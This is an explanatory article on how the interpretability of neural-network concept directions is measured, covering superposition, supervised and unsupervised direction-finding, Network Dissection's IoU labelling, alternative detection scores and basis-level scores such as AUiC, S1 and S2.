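# Metrics for the interpretability of a feature basis, and what they show about unsupervised and supervised concept directions

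## Feature bases and concept directions

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual activations rarely mean much to people, so interpretability research tries to relate them to recognisable concepts, such as a wheel, the colour red or legal prose. One common approach treats the list as a point in a space and looks for directions along which a concept grows stronger or weaker. Several families of methods find such directions, some from examples that people have labelled (supervised) and others from the activations alone (unsupervised). They produce different sets of directions, so researchers need to measure how interpretable each set is, and the choice of measure affects which family looks better.

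### One patch, two directions

A convolutional image classifier slides small filters across an image, so a layer with D filters produces D numbers at each position. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) treat the D numbers at a position as a vector x in a D-dimensional *feature space*. The vector represents the patch of the image around that position. The axes of the space, one per filter, form its *natural basis*. The same description applies to language models, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of patches.

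A *direction* is a vector w, usually scaled to length one. The projection of a patch's vector x onto w is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is written w·x and measures how far the patch lies along w. A direction and a *threshold* b make a *concept detector*, which fires when w·x is greater than b.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and gives a patch of a car the vector x = (3, 1). With a threshold of 0.5 on each axis, both neurons fire. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees gives the directions w₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and w₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). The projections of x onto these are 3.0 and −1.0, so with the same thresholds only the first detector fires. The rotation doesn't change the network, but if the layer places cars along w₁ and skies along w₂, the new description means "car, not sky", whereas the two positive numbers in the natural basis had no obvious meaning. Running a detector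 at every position marks out a region of the image, which a researcher can compare with a hand-drawn outline of the car.

Researchers use "basis" loosely in this literature. In linear algebra, a basis of a D-dimensional space has exactly D independent vectors. Doumanoglou and colleagues note that a set of concept directions need not be orthogonal and may have more or fewer than D members. They also pair each direction with its threshold, although a threshold is not strictly part of a basis.

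### Why one neuron may answer to several concepts

Reading individual neurons would be simpler than searching for directions, but whether it makes sense depends on the layer, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the neuron axes have a special role, which somewhat favors concepts lining up with them. The paper calls this a privileged basis. The main pathway of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such function. If its activations are rotated and the weights that follow undo the rotation, the model computes the same thing, so its individual axes are no more likely to carry a concept than any other direction.

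Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active together, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent sparsity), it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

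Suppose the pentagon's five features point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and the first neuron's axis is at 0 degrees. If each feature in turn is active alone at strength one, the neuron's value is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The neuron responds fully to one feature and weakly to two others, so it is polysemantic, even though every feature has its own direction. The 0.31 is interference, and a detector with a threshold of 0.4 ignores it. But if both neighbouring features are active at once, the interference adds up to 0.62, and the detector fires even though its own feature is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, because sparse features are seldom active together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical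 ones may need cleaner directions.

An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. This is why researchers learn "overcomplete" dictionaries, which contain many more directions than the layer has neurons.

It is less certain how far the toy result applies to large models. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because polysemanticity can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. They are similarly careful about the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. The evidence supports it for many concepts, but some representations are curved or spread over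 several dimensions. If a set of single directions misses such a concept, the cause may be the assumption rather than the method that found the set.

### Fitting directions with labels and without

A supervised direction starts from labelled examples of a chosen concept. The standard method trains a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from activations without it, then takes the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary as the direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named this vector the *concept activation vector*. Their version needs only a small set of pictures of the concept, such as striped things (some of their experiments used 30), and a set of random pictures for contrast. Other researchers train the classifiers on images with a label for every pixel, which requires far more annotation but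 specifies where in the image the concept is.

A still simpler method subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of those with it. In its regression form, the classifier finds the weights that best predict the label from the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that the difference of class means solves the opposite regression, giving the vector that best predicts the activations from the label. The two results can point in noticeably different directions.

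Without labels, methods usually choose directions by how well they reconstruct the activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, express several of these methods as one problem. Each method stacks the activations of many examples into a matrix A, then finds a small set of directions V and coefficients U such that UVᵀ is as close to A as possible. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V.

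Principal component analysis (PCA) minimises the reconstruction error with directions at right angles to one another, which is the same as finding the directions of greatest variance. It can miss a concept that every example shares, because such a concept has no variance; Fel and colleagues give the example of the dog's head in a set of dog pictures. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the same error but allows no negative numbers, so it can only build an activation by adding parts together. On a ResNet50 image classifier, Fel and colleagues found that NMF had a slightly higher relative error than PCA (0.57 against 0.54). However, the PCA directions changed much more than the NMF directions when they refitted both methods to different subsets of the images (0.38 against 0.14 on their stability score, where lower is more stable).

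A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) uses an encoder to compute coefficients z from an activation h, and a decoder D to reconstruct h from z. It is trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty drives most coefficients to zero. Some later versions drop it and keep only the k largest coefficients. The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the layer has dimensions, and each entry, together with its activation, is called a *latent*.

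Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent. In practice, it equalises the variance in all directions, then looks for those along which the data are least Gaussian. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies this method to language models. Classical ICA finds at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. The unsupervised method of Doumanoglou and colleagues relies on neither reconstruction nor independence. It extracts a basis by rotating the feature space so that few detectors fire on any one patch.

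Supervised methods can find only concepts that someone thought to label beforehand. Unsupervised methods avoid this restriction, but many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, a problem central to the argument of *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025). Small changes to an SAE's sparsity, size or random initialization can produce a quite different decomposition with nearly the same error. Identifying the meaningful dictionary therefore requires a measure other than reconstruction error. Unsupervised directions also have no names, so someone must work out what each one detects before checking it against a human concept.

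### Reading a concept and writing it

"The direction of a concept" can mean two different directions, which coincide only in special cases. You project an activation onto the direction that *reads* the concept to measure how much of the concept is there. When the concept becomes stronger, the activation moves along the direction that *writes* it.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, separate them with a very small model. An activation is a sum

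x = αs + βd

where s is the signal direction, α the amount of the concept, d a distractor direction and β the amount of everything in the data that has nothing to do with the concept. Here s is the writing direction. Projecting onto a reading direction w gives w·x = α(w·s) + β(w·d). To recover α exactly, w must satisfy w·s = 1 and w·d = 0. The reading direction has to be perpendicular to the distractor, and nothing requires it to point along the signal.

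In their example, the concept direction is s = (1, 0) and the distractor direction is d = (1, 1), which makes w = (1, −1). A patch with one unit of the concept and two of the distractor is x = (3, 2). Reading it with w gives 3 − 2 = 1, the correct amount of the concept. Reading it with s gives 3, because the distractor adds 2. A patch with the same distractor but no concept is (2, 2). Reading it with w gives 0, and reading it with s gives 2.

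Suppose we want to add one unit of the concept to (3, 2) without changing the distractor. Adding s gives (4, 2), which has two units of the concept and still two of the distractor. Adding w instead gives (4, 1), which has three units of the concept and one of the distractor, so it adds too much of the concept and also removes a unit of the distractor.

If the distractor changes to (1, 2), the reading direction must become (1, −0.5), even though the concept has not changed. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. The other concepts in the data also count as distractors for any one concept, so a classifier's weights for "boat" depend on how the layer represents water.

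The writing direction can be computed from the reading direction. The distinction between the two comes from neuroimaging, where researchers had the same problem interpreting classifiers of brain activity. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses the conversion that Haufe and colleagues proposed in that field, a = Σw, where w is the reading direction, a is the writing direction, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If α and β in the example are independent with variance one, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Σw is (1, 0), the signal direction.

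For a concept with two labels, the difference of class means also estimates the writing direction. Pahde and colleagues compared it with the classifier's direction on concepts they controlled, such as timestamps pasted onto photographs of skin lesions. Across all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three datasets, the difference of means lay closer to the true concept direction, while the classifier separated the examples better. They derived the true direction from pairs of images with and without the concept, which favors a writing direction by construction, so the closer alignment is less surprising than it may sound. Still, the results show that the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one closest to the true direction.

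The difference of means relies on the distractor being independent of the concept. If patches with the concept also have, on average, one more unit of the distractor than patches without it, the difference in the example becomes (2, 1) and no longer points along the signal.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish two kinds of concept direction. The reading (or decoding) direction is used to find where in an image a concept is present, and the writing (or encoding) direction is used to test how the network's prediction responds when the concept's presence varies. Each SAE latent has both, a reading direction in the encoder and a writing direction in the decoder. A concept activation vector is a reading direction, but Kim and colleagues also used it to test causal influence, by measuring how quickly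 the score for "zebra" rises as the activation moves along the vector for "striped". Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means for such tests.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Vision researchers most often call a direction interpretable when it matches a human concept. For example, its detector might fire on the patches a person would label "car" and not on others. This definition depends on a list of concepts, so a direction that tracks something real but unlisted doesn't count as interpretable.

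Interpretability also means that a direction carries only one concept, which is a separate requirement from detecting that concept well. If the directions for "car" and "red" meet at less than a right angle, some cars will register as red whatever their colour, even though both detectors may score respectably on their own concepts.

In a looser sense, a direction is interpretable if someone can describe what makes it fire, without choosing from a list. Such a description may fit the top examples and little else. *ICA Lens* reports an SAE latent whose public label was about code, but which also fired on repeated or template-like text. There may also be directions that nobody can yet describe. Elhage and colleagues imagine a protein-folding model that discovers a chemical structure unknown to its makers, and they do not want a definition of "feature" that excludes it.

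Finally, a feature can be judged by its effect on the model. The definition by Barez and colleagues requires a feature to be causally relevant to the expression of its concept as well as predictive of it. Prediction doesn't establish causal relevance, because a detector can identify boats perfectly from a layer's activations even if the model's later computations don't use that information.

A direction can have one of these properties without the others, so each property needs its own measure. Overlap with annotated regions tests whether a direction matches a human concept, while a test of exclusivity must compare the direction's responses across many concepts. A description should be judged by how well it predicts activations on new inputs. Establishing an effect requires changing the activation and observing the output.

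## Labelling a direction and scoring it as a concept detector

Researchers usually name an unsupervised direction by running its detector over images in which people have outlined many concepts, and finding the concept whose outlines the detector matches best. This gives the direction a label and a score for how well the label fits. Much of the vision literature uses a procedure that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*.

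### Network Dissection step by step

Bau and colleagues applied the procedure to single channels of convolutional networks, but it works for any direction w. It first computes the projection w·x at every position of every image. For a single channel, this projection is the channel's activation. Each image yields a coarse map, for instance a 14 by 14 grid of numbers.

In the second step, Bau and colleagues set a threshold without using labels. They pool a channel's activations over all positions of all images and choose the value that only the top 0.5 per cent exceed (a quantile of 0.005).

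The third step enlarges the map to the annotations' resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages. The detected region M consists of every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.

The fourth step compares M with the region L that annotators outlined for a concept. The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU),

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

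where the vertical bars count pixels and both sums run over images. Suppose the overlaps in three images are 300, 0 and 100 pixels, and the unions are 1,000, 500 and 500. The IoU is 400/2,000, or 0.20. Averaging the three images' separate scores would give 0.17, because summing first gives more weight to images with large regions.

The last step is to repeat the comparison for every concept and give the direction the label with the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the direction counts as a detector. This threshold is low, since detected and annotated regions of the same size need to share only about 8 per cent of their pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They summarise a layer by the number of different concepts it detects. This number fell by 80 per cent when they rotated one layer at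 random.

The concepts come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories: 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to several categories.) A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Colours have an average of 59,250 images each, while scenes have only 38.

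Bau and colleagues also showed raters the 15 images with the strongest responses for each channel and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of phrases written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. These percentages cover only channels that people had already found interpretable. The test was also lenient in one respect, because raters who saw only the strongest responses couldn't tell if the label applied to many other images where the channel did not respond.

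Choosing the best of more than a thousand labels tends to inflate the winning score, because some concepts will match well by chance on the images used to choose the label. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) therefore chose labels on Broden's training split and scored them on its validation split. Doumanoglou and colleagues adopted this method for labelling learned bases. Suppose a direction has an IoU of 0.06 for "sofa" and 0.05 for "armchair" on the training split, but 0.04 and 0.05 on the validation split. It keeps the label "sofa" and scores 0.04. Using separate splits removes the inflation from the score but can't correct a badly chosen label.

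### Concepts that the threshold rules out

The fixed threshold limits the IoU a detector can reach. If a detector fires on a fraction q of all pixels and a concept covers a fraction p, the overlap is at most the smaller of the two, and the union is at least the larger. Therefore

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q).

With the conventional threshold, q is 0.005. For a concept that covers 10 per cent of the pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, even if every pixel the detector marks lies inside the concept. At 12.5 per cent the ceiling falls to 0.04, the cutoff for counting a channel as a detector, so no channel can count as a detector of a larger concept, however closely its activations match that concept. The ceiling is also 0.04 for a concept that covers 0.02 per cent of the pixels, and it is lower for smaller concepts.

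These figures are approximate, because people annotated different concepts on different images. Some images in Broden have no object labels, so Bau and colleagues compute the IoU for an object only on images with at least one labelled object. The detector may fire more or less often on those images than on the whole dataset. If it fires on 1 per cent of their pixels, the highest possible IoU for a concept covering 10 per cent of them doubles to 0.10. Enlarging the activation map after setting the threshold also slightly changes the fraction of pixels on which the detector fires.

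In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi restrict the sums further, to images that contain the concept. This increases the concept's share of the pixels and excludes false positives on all other images. IoU scores from *Net2Vec* and *Network Dissection* are therefore not comparable, even for the same filter.

With a strict threshold, a detector can also fail to respond at all to many images that contain its concept, and the pooled score doesn't show this. When Fong and Vedaldi scored images one by one, the best single filter for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many dog pictures, often because no activation passed the threshold.

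Some methods use thresholds other than the top 0.5 per cent. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU for activations between a lower and an upper limit, so that weaker responses can have their own labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the thresholds together with the directions. However, they keep the 0.005 quantile for the natural basis when they compare it with the learned one, so a higher score for the learned basis may be partly due to its thresholds.

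### Choosing a detection score

Precision, recall and the F1 score are alternatives to IoU for scoring a detector. *Precision* (P) is the share of detected patches that contain the concept, and *recall* (R) is the share of the concept's patches that the detector finds. The *F1 score* combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

Two other common scores need no fixed threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a random patch with the concept has a higher projection than a random patch without it, with ties counting as half. *Average precision* is the mean of the precision at each threshold, weighted by the recall gained at each step as the threshold is lowered.

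Suppose a dataset has 100,000 patches, and a detector fires on 80 per cent of the patches that contain its concept and on 1 per cent of the others. For simplicity, assume the projection takes only two values, the higher one when the detector fires. The table shows how the detector would score if the concept were rare (100 patches) or common (20,000 patches).

| Score | Rare concept | Common concept |
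|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Average precision | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.895 |

The AUC is the same in both columns because it depends only on how the detector behaves on each class of patch, not on how many patches each class has. But for the rare concept, the detector makes 80 correct detections and 999 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of the patches on which it fires contain the concept, despite the AUC of 0.895.

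The other scores do reflect the false alarms, but they are hard to compare across concepts. The IoU is ten times higher for the common concept, even though the detector is equally good at telling the two kinds of patch apart. A detector that fired on everything would have an IoU and an average precision of 0.20 for the common concept and 0.001 for the rare one.

IoU and F1 also depend on the quality of both the direction and the threshold. A direction can rank every patch correctly and still have a low IoU because its threshold is too high. Its average precision would be 1, but that doesn't show whether anyone could find a good threshold without labels.

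IoU and F1 always rank two detectors in the same order, since F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), but their totals can rank two bases differently. If one basis has detectors with IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 1.0 and 0.05, the second has the higher total IoU (1.05 against 1.00) but the lower total F1 (1.10 against 1.33).

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores with two sanity checks. In one, they deleted half of a concept's labels at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they added false labels at random until the concept had about twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. IoU, F1 and the ordinary correlation between activations and labels passed both checks, falling for more than 90 per cent of the neurons in each.

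The usual AUC failed, falling for only 53 per cent of neurons after the deletions. For the rare concept in the table, deleting half of the labels cuts the IoU from 0.073 to 0.037, but the AUC falls only from 0.8950 to 0.8948. The AUC barely changes because the deletions turn forty correct detections into false alarms, which have little effect among almost 100,000 negative patches.

Oikarinen and colleagues class the usual average precision as borderline. It passed on real neurons but failed a theoretical version of the check with added labels when the concept was present in exactly half of the inputs. (Their terminology can mislead: they treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the concept as the prediction, so the usual AUC and average precision appear as "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC", and precision and recall change places.)

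They also tested the scores on neurons whose concepts they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation was best at scoring correct labels above incorrect ones, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and F1 and 0.69 for the usual average precision. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that thresholding discards useful information and that no single cut-off suits all neurons. So IoU is a defensible score for labelling, but probably not the best available.

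The choice of metric also matters when comparing kinds of basis. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that earlier researchers scored a supervised basis by its mean average precision and the natural basis by how many of its detectors exceeded an IoU cut-off. These scores are on different scales, so they cannot be used to tell which basis is more interpretable.

### Starting from the direction or from the concept

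Network Dissection takes each direction and finds its best concept. *Net2Vec* takes each concept and finds its best filter. The two can give quite different pictures of the same scores. Suppose three directions have these IoUs:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Direction 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Direction 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Labelling each direction with the concept it detects best gives "dog", "dog" and "car". No direction is labelled "cat", although direction 1 detects cats better than direction 2 detects dogs. Matching each concept to its best direction instead assigns dog and cat to direction 1 and car to direction 3, leaving direction 2 without a concept. A summary of the directions' labels can therefore miss concepts that the basis represents, while a summary of the concepts' best scores doesn't reflect useless directions or directions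 that serve several concepts.

A third option is to match directions with concepts one-to-one, choosing the pairs that maximise the total score. Here that pairs direction 1 with "cat" and direction 2 with "dog", since 0.15 + 0.12 is more than 0.20 + 0.05. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses one-to-one matching to compare an SAE's directions with the known features of synthetic data. To check whether the latents fire at the right times, the paper instead matches each latent with its most correlated feature, even if another latent has the same match.

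This kind of sharing is common in real networks. Fong and Vedaldi found that around 15 per cent of the filters in AlexNet's first layer were each the best filter for at least 20 concepts. In most layers, a substantial portion of the filters were not the best for any concept.

They also asked whether a concept needs more than one filter. For each concept, they learned a weight for every filter in the layer, added up the weights of the filters that exceeded their thresholds at a given position, and marked the position if the total was high enough. (Because the filters are thresholded before they are combined, the result isn't strictly a direction in the feature space. A second version, which only decides whether an image contains the concept, does use a linear combination of the raw activations, averaged over the image.)

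On average, the combinations of filters outlined concepts better than the best single filters, and up to four times better for some colours. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they did at least as well for 76 per cent of the concepts. Most of the exceptions were either very small objects or concepts with so few training images that the weights overfitted. With only 10 or 20 examples of a concept, picking one existing filter can therefore be safer than fitting hundreds of weights to find a supervised direction.

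Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only the filters with the largest weights and refitting. Performance at outlining concepts peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

Language-model researchers call the corresponding method *sparse probing*. A sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero coefficients, so it predicts a concept from no more than k neurons or latents. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used such probes to search seven language models for more than 100 features, including whether a text is in French or contains Python code.

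Choosing the k neurons is hard because a layer with 2,048 neurons has about 300 trillion possible sets of five. One shortcut is to rank the neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the concept, keep the top k, and fit a classifier to those. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, selects latents this way for k = 1, 2 and 5. With k = 1, sparse probing is a search for the single latent that best classifies the concept. *SAEBench* concentrates on this case because a one-to-one relation is the easiest for people to interpret. Larger values of k allow for concepts that several latents represent together.

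Gurnee and colleagues use F1 as their main score but also examine precision and recall separately. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons are polysemantic or represent something broader than the intended concept. High precision with low recall suggests that they represent something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French. These interpretations depend on the negative examples. A probe for "politician" can succeed by detecting names of people if the negative examples are random words, or by detecting anything political if they are only other people's names.

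*SAEBench* reports accuracy instead, which is informative only when positive examples are reasonably common. If a concept occurs in 0.1 per cent of the examples, a probe that labels every example negative is 99.9 per cent accurate. Accuracy also varies with the random seed. Chanin tested one SAE repeatedly with different seeds and concluded that, at k = 1, single-run accuracies for two SAEs must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, reduces this threshold to 0.004.

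### When no single concept fits

Some directions respond to a recognisable mixture of concepts. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by joining labels with AND, OR and NOT. One channel's label became "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The score is still the IoU, but it uses the region that satisfies the formula instead of the region annotated with a single concept.

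Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which give about 12 billion possible formulas of three concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT. They therefore used beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, tries extending each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. This is fast, but it can miss the best formula because it discards concepts that score poorly alone and would be useful in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a faster version of beam search that first estimates each candidate's IoU and skips those that cannot reach the top group.

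Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas combining up to ten concepts. One channel's single-concept label, "bullring", had an IoU of 0.05 and described only a special case of what the channel detected. Its ten-concept formula, which covered tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds but excluded football fields, reached 0.17.

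An increase in IoU is expected, however, because longer formulas offer more ways to fit the same region. A high score also doesn't show that a channel has one meaning, because a list of unrelated concepts joined by OR can describe a polysemantic channel very well. Mu and Andreas had to inspect the formulas by hand to distinguish meaningful combinations from unrelated ones. Of 128 randomly chosen channels, they judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination and 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

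The method also works on text. For a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, Mu and Andreas used concepts such as "the first sentence contains the word *man*". Several neurons followed crude rules, such as firing when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The better a formula described a neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). A neuron that detects a nameable concept well may therefore be a sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

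None of these methods can label a direction with a concept that the annotators left out. Bau and colleagues say this is why the labels in AlexNet's first layer were poor, as Broden's colours and textures matched only a minority of the interpretable channels there.

A missing concept can also produce a plausible but wrong label. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) shows a channel that the procedure labelled "chequered" but people described as detecting windows. Compositional labels can make such cases easier to spot. Mu and Andreas found a channel labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", concepts with no obvious connection. The pictures showed that it responded to vertical rails, which Broden does not annotate.

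A low score against a fixed list of concepts can mean that the direction is meaningless, that its threshold is wrong, or that it tracks something nobody annotated. The last possibility puts unsupervised directions at a particular disadvantage, because a supervised direction always has its concept on the list. Descriptions written by a language model are not limited to a fixed list, but they need a different kind of test.

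## From single scores to a score for the whole basis

A layer with 512 directions has 512 labels and 512 scores. To rank bases, researchers must combine the scores into a single number, and the ranking can depend on how they combine them. For example, a basis may have several good detectors for "sky" and none for "lamp", or have a higher total score than another only because it has more directions.

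### Averages and counts

The obvious way to score a whole supervised basis is to average the scores of its classifiers. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) fitted a linear classifier to each of 660 object and part concepts from Broden. They trained each classifier on 20 negative patches for every positive one, with five rounds of searching for the negatives it was most likely to get wrong. They then averaged the classifiers' average precision on held-out images to get the *mean average precision* (mAP). The mAP was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16, 0.784 for ResNet18 and 0.804 for ResNet50, measured at the last convolutional layer of each of these scene classifiers.

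These figures are comparable because all four networks were tested on the same 660 concepts. They show that a flat boundary separates the concepts better in some networks' activations than in others. As a score for a set of directions, however, mAP depends on which concepts are averaged. If four detectors have average precisions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the mean is 0.60, and dropping the worst detector raises it to 0.73. An unsupervised basis is labelled only with the concepts its directions happen to match, so its mAP would leave out every concept it missed.

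Bau and colleagues count the different concepts detected, which avoids this problem because a missed concept adds nothing to the count. But with their cut-off of 0.04, an IoU of 0.041 counts as much as one of 0.60, while one of 0.039 isn't counted at all. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) object that this could give "a false sense of security", because a layer could get the highest score even if every channel only just passed the cut-off.

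### The area under the inspectability curve

Losch and colleagues replace the single cut-off with a range of cut-offs. They first measure the overlap between a channel and a concept with a balanced score m, the mean of two IoUs. One is the usual IoU, and the other is the IoU between the pixels outside the detected region and those outside the annotated region. For each channel-concept pair, they choose the activation threshold that maximizes m. Each channel then takes the label with the highest m, and several channels may share a label.

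The *inspectability curve* shows the fraction of channels whose m reaches a cut-off ξ, as ξ rises from 0.5 to 1. The score for the layer is twice the area under this curve (AUiC). For K channels,

AUiC = (2/K) ∫ (number of channels with m ≥ ξ) dξ, from ξ = 0.5 to 1.

The factor of 2 makes the highest possible score 1. Starting at 0.5 removes credit for trivial detectors. A channel that never fires has an IoU of 0 inside a small concept's region and almost 1 outside it, so its m is just under 0.5. A channel that fires everywhere has an m of 0.10 for a concept covering 20 per cent of the pixels. Neither channel adds to the AUiC, although the second has an ordinary IoU of 0.20.

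The AUiC is an average over channels, where each channel contributes 2m − 1 if its m is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For example, a channel with m = 0.6 counts at every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6, so it adds an area of 0.1, or 0.2 after doubling. For a small concept with few false alarms, the outside IoU is close to 1, so 2m − 1 is close to the ordinary IoU. In such cases, the AUiC is roughly the mean IoU at the best available thresholds.

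Losch and colleagues argue that ordinary IoU is biased against small concepts. They had trained one channel to detect hair, but its best labels by ordinary IoU were "torso" (0.07) and "painted" (0.06). With the balanced score, they were "person" (0.57) and "hair" (0.55). Balancing alone can't explain this change. A balanced score of 0.55 for hair requires an ordinary IoU of at least 0.10, which would have ranked above "torso". The two methods must therefore have marked different regions, probably because they used different thresholds.

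Fitting the thresholds makes the score usable for channels with unusual activations. For channels that output only 0 or 1, Network Dissection's fixed quantile can set the threshold at 1, which no activation exceeds. In one such layer, Losch and colleagues labeled 20 of 25 channels, compared with 4 using Network Dissection's default settings. But the AUiC, as defined, uses the same images to choose the threshold and label and to measure the overlap, so it tends to be too high.

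### S1 and S2

Doumanoglou and colleagues adapted the inspectability curve to score supervised and unsupervised bases on the same scale. They used the ordinary IoU on the validation split and varied the cut-off from 0 to 1. A supervised basis skips the labelling step because its labels are already known.

Their first score is

S1 = ∫ N(ξ) dξ, from ξ = 0 to 1,

where N(ξ) is the number of directions whose validated IoU is at least ξ. A direction with an IoU of 0.30 counts at every cut-off up to 0.30 and at none above it. It therefore adds a strip of height 1 and width 0.30 to the area. The same holds for every other direction, so S1 is simply the sum of the IoUs:

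S1 = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_I,

where φᵢ is the validated IoU of direction i and I is the number of directions.

The second score, S2, replaces N(ξ) with ψ(ξ), the number of *different labels* that have at least one detector with an IoU of ξ or more. Suppose two directions have the label "sky", with IoUs of 0.38 and 0.30. The label counts once at every cut-off up to 0.38, so it adds 0.38 to the area, and the weaker detector adds nothing. This gives

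S2 = the sum, over the different labels, of the best IoU for each label.

The best of several non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum, so S2 is never greater than S1. The two are equal when no label repeats, which is why a supervised basis with one direction per concept always has the same value for both. (They are also equal if every repeated detector has an IoU of zero.)

Suppose a supervised basis has detectors for sky, tree, car and lamp with IoUs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.04. Then S1 = S2 = 0.84. An unsupervised basis of the same size has two detectors labelled "sky" (0.38 and 0.30) and two labelled "tree" (0.28 and 0.22). Its S1 is 1.18 and its S2 is 0.38 + 0.28 = 0.66. The unsupervised basis scores lower on S2 but higher on S1, even though its best detectors for sky and tree are slightly weaker than the supervised ones.

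The areas under the curves give the same result. For the unsupervised basis, ψ is 2 up to a cut-off of 0.28, 1 from there to 0.38, and 0 after that, so the area is 2 × 0.28 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.66.

S2 counts only the concepts that directions receive as labels, so it can leave out other concepts they detect. In the earlier example of dogs, cats and cars, the three directions had the labels "dog" (0.20), "dog" (0.12) and "car" (0.30), so S1 is 0.62 and S2 is 0.50. Cats don't add to S2 because no direction has the label "cat", even though the first direction detects cats with an IoU of 0.15. Adding up the best IoU for each concept, regardless of labels, would give 0.65. The best one-to-one matching of directions to concepts would give 0.57.

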